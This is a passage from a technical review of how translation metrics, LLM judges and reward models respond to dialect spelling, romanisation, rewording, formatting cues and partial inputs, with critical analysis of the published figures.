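- C: "Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige beschtraft worde" (six members of staff were punished because of injuries)

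A metric succeeds if the gap between the correct versions is smaller than the distance from the lower of them to the wrong one:

$$|s_A - s_B| < \min(s_A, s_B) - s_C .$$

This is stricter than requiring C to score lowest. For example, if A, B and C scored 80, 74 and 70, the metric would fail, because the spelling change lowered the score by 6 points and the wrong verb lowered it by only another 4.

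The table gives the success rates and the segment-level Kendall correlation with human ratings, with Bern first and Zurich second. The last three rows are for COMET models that Aepli and colleagues trained.

| Metric | Correlation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.142, 0.163 | 13.5%, 19.4% |
| chrF++ | 0.076, 0.079 | 12.1%, 14.5% |
| COMET-22 | 0.184, 0.212 | 24.3%, 30.6% |
| CometKiwi | 0.146, 0.142 | 24.0%, 29.0% |
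| Own COMET | 0.180, 0.194 | 22.1%, 23.4% |
| with typing errors in training | 0.223, 0.233 | 23.7%, 29.0% |
| with Swiss German text in training | 0.286, 0.317 | 32.0%, 34.7% |

Aepli and colleagues compare these rates with a chance level of 50%, which seems too high. If a metric scored the three texts at random, C would come last a third of the time, and in about half of those cases the gap between C and the next text would be larger than the gap between the other two, so chance is about 17%. The string metrics do about as well as random scores or slightly worse. COMET-22 does better, but a metric that fails on two thirds of the cases is still unreliable for single sentences.

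These effects do not appear in comparisons of whole systems. COMET-22's scores had a Pearson correlation of about 0.90 with human ratings in both dialects. The ten systems differed enough in quality for the effect of spelling to average out.

The encoder was trained on 500,000 Swiss German sentences from the web before it was trained on ratings. This helped more than adding typing errors, but it also changed how well the metric worked for other languages. Typing errors are an option for dialects with little text online. One likely reason they help is that misspelled words split into tokens much as words in dialect spelling do, a similarity that *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) found for synthetic noise in general.

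Researchers who translate into dialects have since looked for alternatives to these metrics. *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech* (2025) reports that a program that only copied the standard Korean earned a high BLEU score for translation into the Jeju dialect, and proposes two new measures of dialect fidelity. *Vuyko Mistral* (2025), on the Hutsul dialect of Ukrainian, cites the Swiss German results as a reason to rely on an LLM judge. The judge may be an improvement, but the project had no human ratings to check it against.

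### Five Indian languages in Latin letters

Changing the script can alter a text more than any change of dialect, since it can replace every character. Salvin and Hingmire ran the most controlled test of this so far. They used IndicMT Eval, which has 1,400 rated translations from English into each of five Indian languages. They romanised every translation and reference, rewriting them in Latin letters with a program called IndicXlit, and left the English sources and human ratings unchanged.

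The table shows COMET-22's average score out of 100 in each language's own script and in Latin letters. The last three columns show how the Spearman correlation with human ratings changed for three metrics.

| Language | Own script | Latin | Change | COMET-22 | BLEURT | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 85.70 | 70.61 | −15.09 | 0.590 → 0.341 | 0.522 → 0.339 | 0.438 → 0.375 |
| Tamil | 84.88 | 77.72 | −7.15 | 0.629 → 0.240 | 0.563 → 0.377 | 0.459 → 0.412 |
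| Malayalam | 84.08 | 70.07 | −14.01 | 0.651 → 0.460 | 0.596 → 0.443 | 0.566 → 0.529 |
| Marathi | 71.92 | 72.94 | +1.02 | 0.487 → 0.278 | 0.443 → 0.286 | 0.354 → 0.313 |
| Hindi | 71.75 | 68.32 | −3.43 | 0.422 → 0.230 | 0.381 → 0.294 | 0.274 → 0.214 |

Scores for single sentences can change much more. One Malayalam translation, about the All Blacks' final match, had a human rating of 25 out of 25. COMET-22 gave it 94.4 in Malayalam script and 56.2 in Latin letters.

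COMET-22 agreed best with the raters in every language's own script and lost the most agreement in every language. On the romanised text, chrF agreed with the raters better than COMET-22 did in four of the five languages. (The published chrF figure for Tamil in its own script is negative, but it seems to have changed places with the figure for TER, an edit-distance metric.)

Salvin and Hingmire attribute the damage to metrics' dependence on an encoder. BERTScore doesn't quite fit this explanation, because it depends entirely on an encoder yet lost no more agreement than BLEU did in Malayalam. A simpler explanation, which covers both BERTScore and the string metrics, is that the same program romanised the translation and the reference, so the words they shared still matched. Metrics based on matching words could still detect those matches, whereas COMET and BLEURT apply a network trained on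 ratings of text in its usual script.

### How much of the gap between languages is due to script

Salvin and Hingmire also conclude that script is the main reason scores differ between languages. Hindi and Marathi use Devanagari, and the other three languages have their own scripts. Grouping the translations by script accounts for 22.9% of the variance in COMET-22's scores in the original scripts, but only 1.5% after romanisation.

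The human ratings suggest another reason for the lower Devanagari scores. Annotators put 661 of the Marathi translations and 535 of the Hindi ones in the most severe error category, but only 35 of the Gujarati ones and 64 of the Malayalam ones. Unless they used the categories very differently, much of the Devanagari text was translated worse, and its lower COMET-22 scores were correct. The gap between Gujarati and Hindi shrank from 13.95 points to 2.29 after romanisation, but COMET-22 may have stopped detecting a real difference in quality. The comparison of one text in two scripts is much stronger evidence because the translation stays the same.

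### Tokens per word and information per token

COMET-22's tokeniser learned its vocabulary mostly from text in Latin letters, but little of that text was in romanised Indian languages. It therefore cuts romanised words into many short pieces, as it does with misspellings. Salvin and Hingmire measure this with two ratios, both of which equal 1 when a language is treated like English. Tokenisation parity is the number of tokens in the translation divided by the number in the English text. Information parity is

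$$\text{IP} = \frac{\text{NLL}(\text{English text})}{\text{NLL}(\text{translation})},$$

where NLL, the negative log-likelihood, measures how hard a text is to predict for BLOOM-560m, a small multilingual language model. They read a low value as little information per token. The formula doesn't divide by the number of tokens, however, so strictly it shows how unfamiliar the whole text is to BLOOM.

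| Language | Tokens relative to English | Information parity |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 1.39 → 1.60 | 0.44 → 0.29 |
| Tamil | 1.32 → 2.35 | 0.55 → 0.17 |
| Malayalam | 1.25 → 1.85 | 0.55 → 0.20 |
| Marathi | 1.17 → 1.64 | 0.49 → 0.28 |
| Hindi | 1.21 → 1.70 | 0.64 → 0.27 |

Romanising made both ratios worse in all five languages. The encoder therefore receives more pieces, each carrying less meaning, which the researchers call the worst combination for telling good translations from bad. Tamil fits this account because it had the largest changes in both ratios and the largest loss of agreement, but Gujarati doesn't, because both its ratios changed least and its average score fell most.

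Salvin and Hingmire answer that Gujarati already had the heaviest burden in its own script, measured as the token ratio divided by information parity. But the five languages in their own scripts rank in the same order on this index as on COMET-22, with the most burdened language scoring highest. If fragmentation lowered scores, one would expect the reverse. The two ratios are useful for flagging text that is unfamiliar to a metric, but they don't predict how its scores will change.

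*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) gives better evidence that splitting alone does harm. Ghosh and Jyothi left every character of a text in place and changed only where the tokeniser split it. Across 27 languages and six tasks, mostly question answering, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7% of its performance on average, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Performance fell more in languages that the tokeniser already splits finely. The same experiment on COMET would separate the effect of the splitting from that of the unfamiliar spelling.

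### Two faults that need different repairs

Romanising shifted the range of scores by a different amount in each language, so a 75 no longer meant the same thing in all of them. It also made COMET-22 worse at ranking translations within a language. These faults are separate, since Marathi's average score hardly moved while the ranking of its translations got much worse. The researchers attribute this to the loss of some of Marathi's diacritics in romanisation, which makes every translation look more like its reference, whatever its quality.

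Rescaling can correct the shifted score ranges but not the order of the scores. Suppose raters rank three translations as good, fair and poor, and the romanised versions score 70, 64 and 67. Adding 15 points gives 85, 79 and 82, so the poor translation still scores higher than the fair one. Any rescaling that keeps the scores in order leaves the rank correlation unchanged. Salvin and Hingmire tried four such corrections on half of the data. The average shift fell from 7.88 points to about 0.6, but the average correlation within languages stayed at 0.31, compared with 0.56 in the original scripts.

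Their repair for the ranges, COMET-QN, borrows quantile normalisation from biology, where it removes differences between laboratory machines. It treats each combination of language and script as a group. Within a group of *n* translations, it replaces the score *sᵢ* by

$$s_i' = Q_R\!\left(\frac{\text{rank}(s_i)}{n+1}\right),$$

where *Q_R* gives the score at that position in a shared reference distribution, here all the scores for text in its own script. In a worked example with five romanised Gujarati translations, the middle one has a score of 78.14 and a position of 3/6. The score halfway up the reference distribution is 83.14, so that becomes its new score.

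This step gives every group the same distribution, so the average shift is zero by construction. The meaningful test is the correlation between the human ratings and the pooled scores from all ten groups, which rose from 0.300 to 0.399.

That list mixes romanised text with text in its own script, so the gain shows that COMET-QN helps with such mixtures. It doesn't show that the method makes Gujarati and Marathi comparable when each is in its own script, which is the more common need. COMET-QN assumes that all groups contain equally good translations, and Salvin and Hingmire warn that it erases any real difference between them. Here it would give the Marathi and Gujarati translations the same average, although annotators found severe errors in far more of the Marathi ones.

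*XQ-MEval* (2026) avoids this assumption. It took careful human translations from English into nine languages and used GPT-4o to insert major errors, which native speakers checked. It then combined up to five errors per sentence, so translations with the same number of errors should deserve the same score in every language. Regression metrics such as COMET nevertheless scored them differently across languages and deducted different amounts per error. Normalising each language's scores with these translations is safer than using COMET-QN, because their quality is known. Several of the nine languages use the Latin alphabet, so a difference in score range between two languages may not come from their scripts.

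To recover the lost ordering, Salvin and Hingmire trained a second model to predict a translation's original COMET-22 score from its romanised score and the token ratios. When tested on a language left out of its training, the model recovered an average of 17.1% of the lost agreement. Results ranged from 38.6% for Gujarati to −20.3% for Marathi, where the model reduced agreement further. It has little practical use in this form because its inputs include the token ratios for the original script, and anyone who has the text in that script can score it directly.

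### Whether readers would accept the romanised text

The script study has no human ratings of the romanised translations. Many people write Indian languages in Latin letters online, but readers may find a news sentence less natural that way and rate it slightly lower, so part of the fall in the averages could be fair. The loss of ordering is harder to explain this way, because readers would have to dislike some romanised translations much more than others.

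IndicXlit also makes mistakes. In published tests it converts 60.5% of words correctly, or 72.1% with an extra ranking step, though these tests are for converting Latin letters into Indian scripts and count valid alternative spellings as errors. Salvin and Hingmire argue that such noise would have hurt all the metrics alike. But if the program misspells a word the same way in the translation and the reference, chrF still counts a match, while COMET has to process a spelling that no one uses. Some of COMET-22's loss may therefore come from bad romanisation.

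Consistent spelling makes the string metrics look better than they would on real messages, where people romanise the same word in several ways. Swiss German is closer to this kind of varied spelling, and chrF++ had the lowest correlation of all the metrics tested on it.

The results cover one version of COMET and five languages whose scripts work on similar principles. CometKiwi and xCOMET use the same tokeniser, so they probably share the weakness, but the study did not test them. It also did not test MetricX or the prompted language models that now lead the WMT rankings.

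## Language model judges and reward models

Prompted language models now lead the WMT rankings, and reward models score the responses that developers use to train chatbots. The edits from earlier tests can be reused for both, but these models differ from metrics like COMET in three ways that affect the test.

A language model judge takes instructions as well as a text, so a tester can keep the text fixed and reword the instructions. Most reward models take no such instructions, but they score the response together with the user's prompt, so rewording the prompt can also change the reward.

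When the output is a choice between two texts, it hides small effects, because a judge whose probability of answering "A" falls from 90% to 60% will usually still answer "A". The order of the texts also matters. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of JudgeSense, their test of judges, partly because it always showed the correct text first, so a judge that answered "A" every time would have looked accurate and perfectly stable.

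Finally, a judge can give different answers to the same input, even at temperature zero, the setting that makes a language model pick its most probable word. In JudgeSense, agreement between two runs of an identical prompt ranged from 63% to 100%. Tests of judges therefore need repeated runs, which are unnecessary for most reward models because they compute a score in a single pass without any random choice.

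### Rewording the text or rewording the instructions

Suppose two judges score two translations, *h* and *h*′, that are equally good and mean the same thing. Instruction *I* is "Rate the quality of this translation from 0 to 100", and *I*′ is "How good is this translation, on a scale from 0 to 100?" The scores are invented.

| Judge | *h* with *I* | *h*′ with *I* | *h* with *I*′ | *h*′ with *I*′ |
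|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| B | 84 | 75 | 84 | 75 |

Changing the wording of the translation doesn't affect judge A's scores, but they are eight points lower under *I*′. Judge B gives the same scores under both sets of instructions, but scores *h*′ nine points lower than *h*. A team that compares two translation systems with one fixed prompt can safely use judge A, while judge B would give an advantage to whichever system writes like *h*. If two teams use different prompts, comparing their published scores will be misleading with judge A but not with judge B.

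A tester who wants to know both can score all four combinations, each at least twice. This also shows whether the effects interact, for example if a judge penalises *h*′ under only one of the instructions.

### How reWordBench tests reward models

RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. A model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it ranks the better response higher. In 2025, Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations to these pairs to make reWordBench:

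- Nine fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation marks or putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text.
- Ten noisier edits, including paraphrases, back-translation, typing errors and lookalike characters.
- Nine changes for particular subjects, such as shortening the variable names in Python code.

The researchers tested ten of the top open models on RewardBench in December 2024. Seven were classifiers with 3 to 27 billion parameters that score each response numerically. The other three were language models that read both responses and name the better one. For these, they compared the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B" instead of sampling an answer, which avoids most random variation between runs.

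The benchmark scores how a reward model orders two responses because many of the edits, such as the added quotation marks, make both responses slightly worse, so a lower reward may be fair. Some edits that hardly affected accuracy still changed the raw rewards a lot. This matters when people use the reward to train another model, since many training methods use the size of the reward as well as the order.

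Accuracy doesn't fully measure whether a model's rankings stay the same after an edit. If a model ranks a pair wrongly before the edit and correctly afterwards, its ranking has changed, but its accuracy goes up. The accuracy of one of the classifiers, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, rose from 71% to 83% when meaningless phrases like "and true is true" followed each text. The model must have reversed at least 12% of its rankings, and the benchmark counts this as an improvement.

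### Spaces, typing errors and paraphrases

The table shows accuracy before and after three of the edits for seven of the models. The typing errors replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard in 30% of words. Llama-3-70B wrote the paraphrases, which reword the prompt and both responses. The starting accuracies differ slightly because the paraphrase and typing-error tests exclude the mathematics problems.

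| Reward model | Spaces around punctuation | Typing errors | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 91% → 90% | 90% → 84% | 90% → 76% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92% → 91% | 91% → 87% | 91% → 75% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 88% → 86% | 85% → 84% | 85% → 73% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 71% → 69% | 75% → 81% | 75% → 65% |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 89% → 89% | 88% → 82% | 88% → 80% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 85% → 82% | 83% → 66% | 83% → 68% |
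| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 93% → 92% | 92% → 90% | 92% → 82% |

Extra spaces had almost no effect. Typing errors lowered results by a few points for most models but by 17 points for the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, so a larger model is not always more robust. Paraphrasing lowered results by 8 to 16 points for every model in the table.

Some of the accuracy lost after paraphrasing may come from rewrites that repair the worse response or spoil the better one. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of paraphrases by hand. But such changes would have to be very common to explain the whole loss. If a model identifies the truly better response 91% of the time, and paraphrasing reverses the true order in a share *ε* of pairs, the model will agree with the old label on only 9% of those pairs, so its measured accuracy will fall by 0.82*ε*. A fall of 16 points would require an *ε*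 of about 0.2, or one pair in five. If paraphrasing instead made the two responses equally good, it would have to do so in about two pairs in five to produce the same fall.

Replacing Latin letters with lookalikes from other alphabets lowered accuracy more than any of these edits. Eight of the models fell to between 51% and 63%, when guessing would give 50%. BERTScore also became almost useless on such text. Unfamiliar tokens are the likely reason in both cases.

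Not all 28 transformations test invariance. Some encode the prompt in a simple cipher, so a model that fails may just be bad at deciphering. Others add long "jailbreak" instructions meant to make a chatbot answer harmful requests, which changes what the prompt asks for. The average over the whole benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how well a model handles rewording.

The edits changed the ranking of the models. The classifier that was most accurate before the edits lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits. These reward models are two years old, though, and developers have since released many others. Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores.

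### Answer formats in mathematics problems

The clearest surface cue is in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the better response always puts its final answer in a box with the LaTeX command `\boxed` and the worse response always puts it under the heading "# Answer". A model could therefore pick the better response by its format without checking the mathematics.

Wu and colleagues swapped the formats of correct and wrong responses without changing the reasoning or the answers. The accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from over 95% to 73%. On average, rewards for correct responses went down and rewards for wrong ones went up, as one would expect if the model rewarded the box itself.

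A simple calculation roughly estimates how much the format mattered. Suppose format decides a share *c* of the pairs, and the reward model ranks the rest by content with accuracy *a*. Then accuracy is *c* + (1 − *c*)*a* before the swap and (1 − *c*)*a* after it, so the difference equals *c*. Here *c* is about 0.22 and *a* is about 0.94, so under these assumptions format decided more than a fifth of the pairs, and the reward model ranked nearly all the others correctly by content.

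The cue affected the other models to different degrees. After the swap, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B fell from 91% to 71% and URM from 98% to 91%, while internlm2-20b-reward rose by one percentage point from 94%. A high score on the original problems therefore doesn't mean that a model relied on the format.

Labels in Python code had an even larger effect. When the researchers wrote the comment "# bad" after each line of the correct program and "# good" after each line of the wrong one, accuracy fell to between 10% and 63%. When they wrote "# bad" in both programs, nine of the ten models still scored 88% or more. The comments don't change what either program does, so the models gave a label more weight than the code.

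### Reworded responses in front of a judge

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that makes similar edits to test LLM judges. The software paraphrases a response, changes its layout (blank lines, extra spaces and indentation), and makes it longer or shorter. It also tests sensitivity by rewriting some responses so that the correct verdict changes.

The judges tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o mini wrote the edits, Gemini 3 Pro checked them, and people reviewed the results. The table shows how often the four judges, on average, gave the expected verdict. Persuade contains student essays scored from 1 to 6. For HarmBench and FORTRESS, the judges mainly give a yes-or-no verdict about harmful content.

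| Version of the response | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, scored repeatedly | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Paraphrased | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Three layout changes | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes harm judges more than paraphrases do, but the first row casts doubt on this. On Persuade, the judges were wrong about the unedited essays as often as about those with changed layouts, so the layout changes probably had little to do with the low figures. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did much more damage than layout changes. Only the HarmBench results fit the conclusion. This comparison is valid only if the repeated scores come from similar responses and the software compared them with the same labels.

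The main measure compares a judge's verdict with the expected verdict rather than with the judge's own verdict on the unedited text. A judge that gives every version of an essay a 4 when the label is 5 therefore scores 0%, even though it is perfectly invariant. The software has a separate test for run-to-run noise, the repeated scoring in the first row, but its result is not subtracted from the others.

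The samples are also tiny, at about ten responses per test, so a single judge's figure has a margin of error of roughly 30 points either way. Averaging four judges reduces this error less than it seems to, because they all scored the same responses. The software is useful, but we can't tell from these first results which judge or edit is worst.

### Twenty-five judges and two wordings

JudgeSense has much more data and rewords the judge's instructions instead of the text being judged. It contains 880 items from existing collections with human labels. The judge receives each item with two wordings of the same instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO". JudgeSense corrects the results for the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts, so a negative number means the judge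 agrees with itself less when the instruction is reworded than when it is repeated exactly.

The 25 judges come from eight developers and include Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. None are from OpenAI. All but Opus ran at temperature zero. The table gives the average penalty across the judges that were consistent enough to interpret.

| Task | Possible answers | Change in agreement | Clearly above 2 points |
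|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −18.1 points | yes |
| Accuracy of a statement | yes or no | −5.7 points | yes |
| Better of two responses | A or B | −4.5 points | no |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | −3.4 points | no |

The last column shows whether the average loss was significantly larger than 2 points, the smallest effect that the researchers considered important. They set this threshold after seeing the first judge's results. Seven of the judges are Qwen models from Alibaba, which probably share weaknesses, so the test treats each developer's models as related. If it treated all 25 judges as independent, all four tasks would pass this threshold.

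Coherence did worst mainly because it has five possible answers. When the researchers merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the effect shrank from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most of the changed ratings had moved by only one point. Similarly, the effects for choices between two texts may be small partly because the scale is too coarse to show a judge becoming less sure.

Gemini 3.7 Flash was much less sensitive to rewording than Gemini 2.5 Flash. On coherence, rewording lowered self-agreement by 6.2 points for the newer model and 29.8 for the older one. Part of this gap is misleading, because the newer model started with lower self-agreement on identical prompts (90% against 99%) and so had less to lose. But its agreement between wordings was also higher, at 84% against 69%, so the improvement is real. Among the three Qwen3 models, which range from 8 to 32 billion parameters,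 the larger ones were no less sensitive to rewording.

The way a judge is run can make rewording appear to have less effect. When Claude Haiku 4.5 received the items in batches of fifty through an agent program, the gap between its agreement on identical prompts and its agreement between wordings shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4 on coherence. The gap shrank because agreement on identical prompts fell from nearly 100% to 68%, while agreement between wordings fell less, from 79% to 56%.

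### Five wordings and a human comparison

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) used the original wording of each instruction and four rewordings by Claude 3 Opus. They tested GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2.5 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model as judges on 12 data sets, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does.

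To check for noise, they ran identical prompts five times on 100 examples per model, at a temperature just above zero, and kappa was 0.89. With reworded instructions, kappa averaged 0.40 across judges and tasks. The paper also gives a lower overall figure of 0.24, which may include disagreement between different models. Ten human raters who received the different wordings as their instructions reached 0.80.

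The judges were therefore much less consistent than the people, but kappa exaggerates the difference in two ways. On a five-point scale, it counts a change from 4 to 5 as complete disagreement. On yes-or-no questions, it can be low when nearly all answers are the same. For example, if a judge says yes to 95% of items under each of two wordings and its verdicts match for 92%, kappa is only 0.16, because chance alone would produce a 90.5% match. In the actual yes-or-no cases, the answer under the original wording matched the majority of the five 94.7% of the time.

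Temperature can matter as much as wording. When Subasic and colleagues repeated identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7, kappa was 0.39, about as low as when they reworded the instructions at a temperature near zero.

Rewording sometimes changed which system came out best. The researchers had judges evaluate the answers of four language models to questions from SQuAD, a reading test. Under the different wordings, GPT-4o's answers ranked from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus's from first to fourth. On one set of dialogues, the order never changed. The SQuAD rankings may have changed because the four models answered about equally well, so small changes in score could reorder them. The researchers do not report the gaps between the models' scores.

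No wording was best everywhere, and the original was no better than the others. On three data sets with human ratings, scores from the best single wording had correlations of 0.44 to 0.49 with those ratings, within 0.02 of the original's. Averaging the scores from all five wordings raised the correlation to 0.54 to 0.55. Averaging takes five times as many calls, and the researchers did not check whether using five calls in some other way would help equally.

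Subasic and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.1 agreed with each other and concluded that the problem persists in newer models. The comparison is less informative than it looks, because two judges can disagree even when rewording changes neither one's judgments.

### Whether two instructions ask the same question

All of these results depend on the instructions being equivalent, just as tests on responses depend on the edits being harmless. In one pair from Subasic and colleagues, the judge must decide under one instruction whether a response is "understandable" and under the other whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A careful judge could answer yes to the first and no to the second for a dense but correct sentence. Their annotators rated the instruction pairs 76 out of 100 for describing the same task, which is high but leaves room for such cases.

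The instructions in JudgeSense are more alike, which may partly explain why its effects look smaller. But nobody independently rated whether they are equivalent. An automatic check confirmed that both instructions in each pair allow the same set of answers and that "yes" means the same thing in both. In the withdrawn version, "yes" did not always mean the same thing, because one instruction was to say whether a text contained errors. A judge that answered correctly both times therefore seemed to contradict itself.

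In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) largely avoided the problem by making smaller changes. They added typing errors to five words of the instructions, inserted three line breaks, or replaced five words with synonyms. They tested seven judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, at temperature zero, but did not repeat identical prompts as a baseline.

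Their statistical model estimates the quality of each text from its ratings under all the versions. For each version, they measure how much quality varies among texts with the same rating, and compare this spread between versions. They accept a difference of up to 10%. For the fluency of summaries, the difference was 6% for GPT-4o and 60% for GPT-4o mini. No judge stayed within the limit on every criterion. More detailed instructions often reduced the difference, for example from 28% to 10% for GPT-4o on the naturalness of dialogue.

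This measure can miss a shift that affects every rating equally. If a typing error made a judge add one point to every rating, texts with equal ratings would still have equal ratings, and the spread would not change. Testers should also report the average change in the ratings.

### Deciding which verdicts to trust

An average doesn't show which individual verdicts are unreliable. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) try to predict this for panels of judges that choose between two texts by majority vote. For two of their five data sets, they ran five open models, including Qwen3-30B and Llama 4 Scout, with the texts in both orders and three versions of the marking criteria. The three versions differ in more than wording, because the "strict" one tells the judge to reject any text with a material error.

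Instead of repeating the prompts, they read the probability that each judge assigned to "A" at temperature zero. This removes the randomness of sampling an answer, though not small variations in the computation itself. They model the probability *p* that judge *j* prefers the first text of item *i* under condition *c* as

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{ijc}) = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \varepsilon_{ijc}.$$

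Here *q* is the panel's overall preference on that item, *a* is how strongly the judge follows it, and *b* is the judge's own leaning. The condition's effect is the sum of δ, which all the judges share, and κ, which differs between them, and ε is the residual. An item is sensitive if these effects would change its probabilities a lot. The final risk score combines sensitivity, the panel's uncertainty, and how poorly each judge's answer fits the other judges' preferences.

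Averaged over the five data sets, the panels were wrong on 14.7% of items in the half with the lowest risk scores, compared with 17.4% in the half selected using the best simple measure of uncertainty. In one case from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, every judge voted for the same answer, but people had preferred the other. The item's sensitivity was among the highest in the data, so its risk score was 0.967 out of 1.

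It is less clear how much the changed conditions contributed. The method beat its strongest rivals by more on the three data sets with changed conditions than on the two without, but two of those three are small and their results vary a lot. The model estimates one average effect per condition, not per item, so an item's sensitivity depends mostly on how close the panel is to a tie, and only indirectly on whether the verdict on that item changed. A direct count of changed verdicts would be a useful comparison.

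### Judges and trained translation metrics

None of these studies includes a trained translation metric. COMET and MetricX have no instructions to reword, so the tests in JudgeSense and Prompt Lottery cannot be applied to them. reWordBench's accuracies cannot be compared with results on translations, because the texts and the choices are different.

A fair comparison needs both kinds of metric to score the same texts. The tests on sign language translation and on length did this, and neither kind was clearly more robust. The most relevant test compared British and American spelling, and a prompted Gemma 3 model gave both versions the same score much more often than CometKiwi did. The judge's advantage may come partly from rounding. CometKiwi's scores have many decimal places, so almost any edit changes them, while a judge that answers in whole numbers can give the same score even when an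 edit affects it slightly.

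## Finding the surface cue behind a change in score

An invariance test can show that an edit moved a metric's score, but any edit changes several features at once. Replacing "ill" with "unwell" makes a translation three letters longer, swaps a common word for a rarer one, may add a token, and removes a match if the reference has "ill". A fall of ten points could come from any of these changes. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, a second reference helps if the metric depends on words shared with the reference, but not if it penalises rare words.

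### Changing one feature at a time

A matched edit changes one feature and leaves the others alone. Overlap with the reference is the easiest to isolate, because a tester can change it without touching the hypothesis. The tester writes two versions of the hypothesis and two of the reference, one with each word, and scores all four combinations. These are invented scores for "The meeting was postponed to Friday because the director is ill":

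| Hypothesis | Reference with "ill" | Reference with "unwell" |
|---|---|---|
| with "ill" | 90 | 84 |
| with "unwell" | 80 | 88 |

An ordinary test uses only the first column, where the score falls by 10 points. Across the whole table, hypotheses that match the reference average 89 and the others average 82, so matching accounts for 7 of those points. Hypotheses with "unwell" average 84 and those with "ill" average 87, so the choice of word accounts for the other 3.

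Those 3 points could still come from tokens, length or rarity. To test tokens, the tester can keep the letters of "ill" but force the tokeniser to split the word in two, as Ghosh and Jyothi did with whole texts. If the split lowers the score by 1 point, about 2 points are left to explain. To test length, the tester can add or remove an optional word, since "She said that he was ill" and "She said he was ill" mean the same.

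A single word may have quirks, so a tester needs many such sets, and people have to confirm that the versions in each set are equally good. Rare words also tend to split into more tokens. To separate the effect of rarity from the effect of token count, the tester needs exceptions to this pattern, such as rare words that the tokeniser keeps whole.

Some published tests, such as Wu and colleagues' swap of answer formats, come close to this design. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested QE metrics on grammatical gender. Even when the context made the gender clear, the metrics gave the wrong inflection the higher score more often for feminine referents than for masculine ones. This is good evidence of unequal treatment, but gender may not be the whole cause. In German, for instance, "Lehrerin" (female teacher) is longer than "Lehrer", and many feminine forms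 are also rarer.

### Hiding one of the inputs

A partial-input test hides the source or the translation and measures how well a model can predict human ratings from the other. Judging a translation's accuracy requires both texts, so a model with only one should do much worse. If it does nearly as well, something other than accuracy must predict the ratings, such as the translation's fluency. WMT's Sentinel-cand, a metric built for this purpose, never receives the source.

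Sun, Guzmán and Specia argued in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality* (2020) that researchers had overestimated QE models built on pretrained language models. One reason was that most translations in the data sets had good scores. They also found that models tended to predict quality from the translation alone. They and other researchers then built a data set with more varied topics and languages to reduce the problem.

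Behnke, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Bias Mitigation in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, found that the problem persisted in the new data. They trained MonoTransQuest on the source and the translation, then tested it with and without the source. The table shows its Pearson correlation with two human measures, DA ratings and HTER (the amount of editing a translation needed).

| Language pair and measure | Both texts | Translation only |
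|---|---|---|
| English–German, DA | 0.370 | 0.419 |
| English–Chinese, DA | 0.425 | 0.375 |
| English–German, HTER | 0.473 | 0.456 |
| English–Chinese, HTER | 0.334 | 0.310 |

On the English–German DA ratings, the model did slightly better without the source. The full model's correlation varied by about 0.03 between training runs, so the gain may be due to chance, but the source evidently didn't help.

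For Romanian–English, by contrast, the full model's correlation was 0.85 and fell clearly when either text was missing. That data set contains many fluent translations that have little to do with the source, so fluency alone predicts their ratings poorly. Since the model design was the same, the shortcut probably came from the data.

The source alone can also help predict a score. *Poor Man's Quality Estimation* (2023) describes a model that predicts a translation's BLEU score without the reference. Its predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.555 when it had only the translation, 0.553 when it had only the source, and 0.565 when it had both. Each text probably indicates how hard the sentence was to translate, and the model gained almost nothing from comparing them.

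If a model trained on only the translation, without its source, still predicts quality scores well, this suggests that the data contain a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that the full model uses it. Suppose that 90 of 100 translations are either fluent and accurate or clumsy and inaccurate. A model that measures fluency and a model that compares meanings will rank those 90 in much the same order, so only the other ten can distinguish the models. Hiding the source from the full model after training is a more direct test, but the model may then rely on fluency only because the source is missing.

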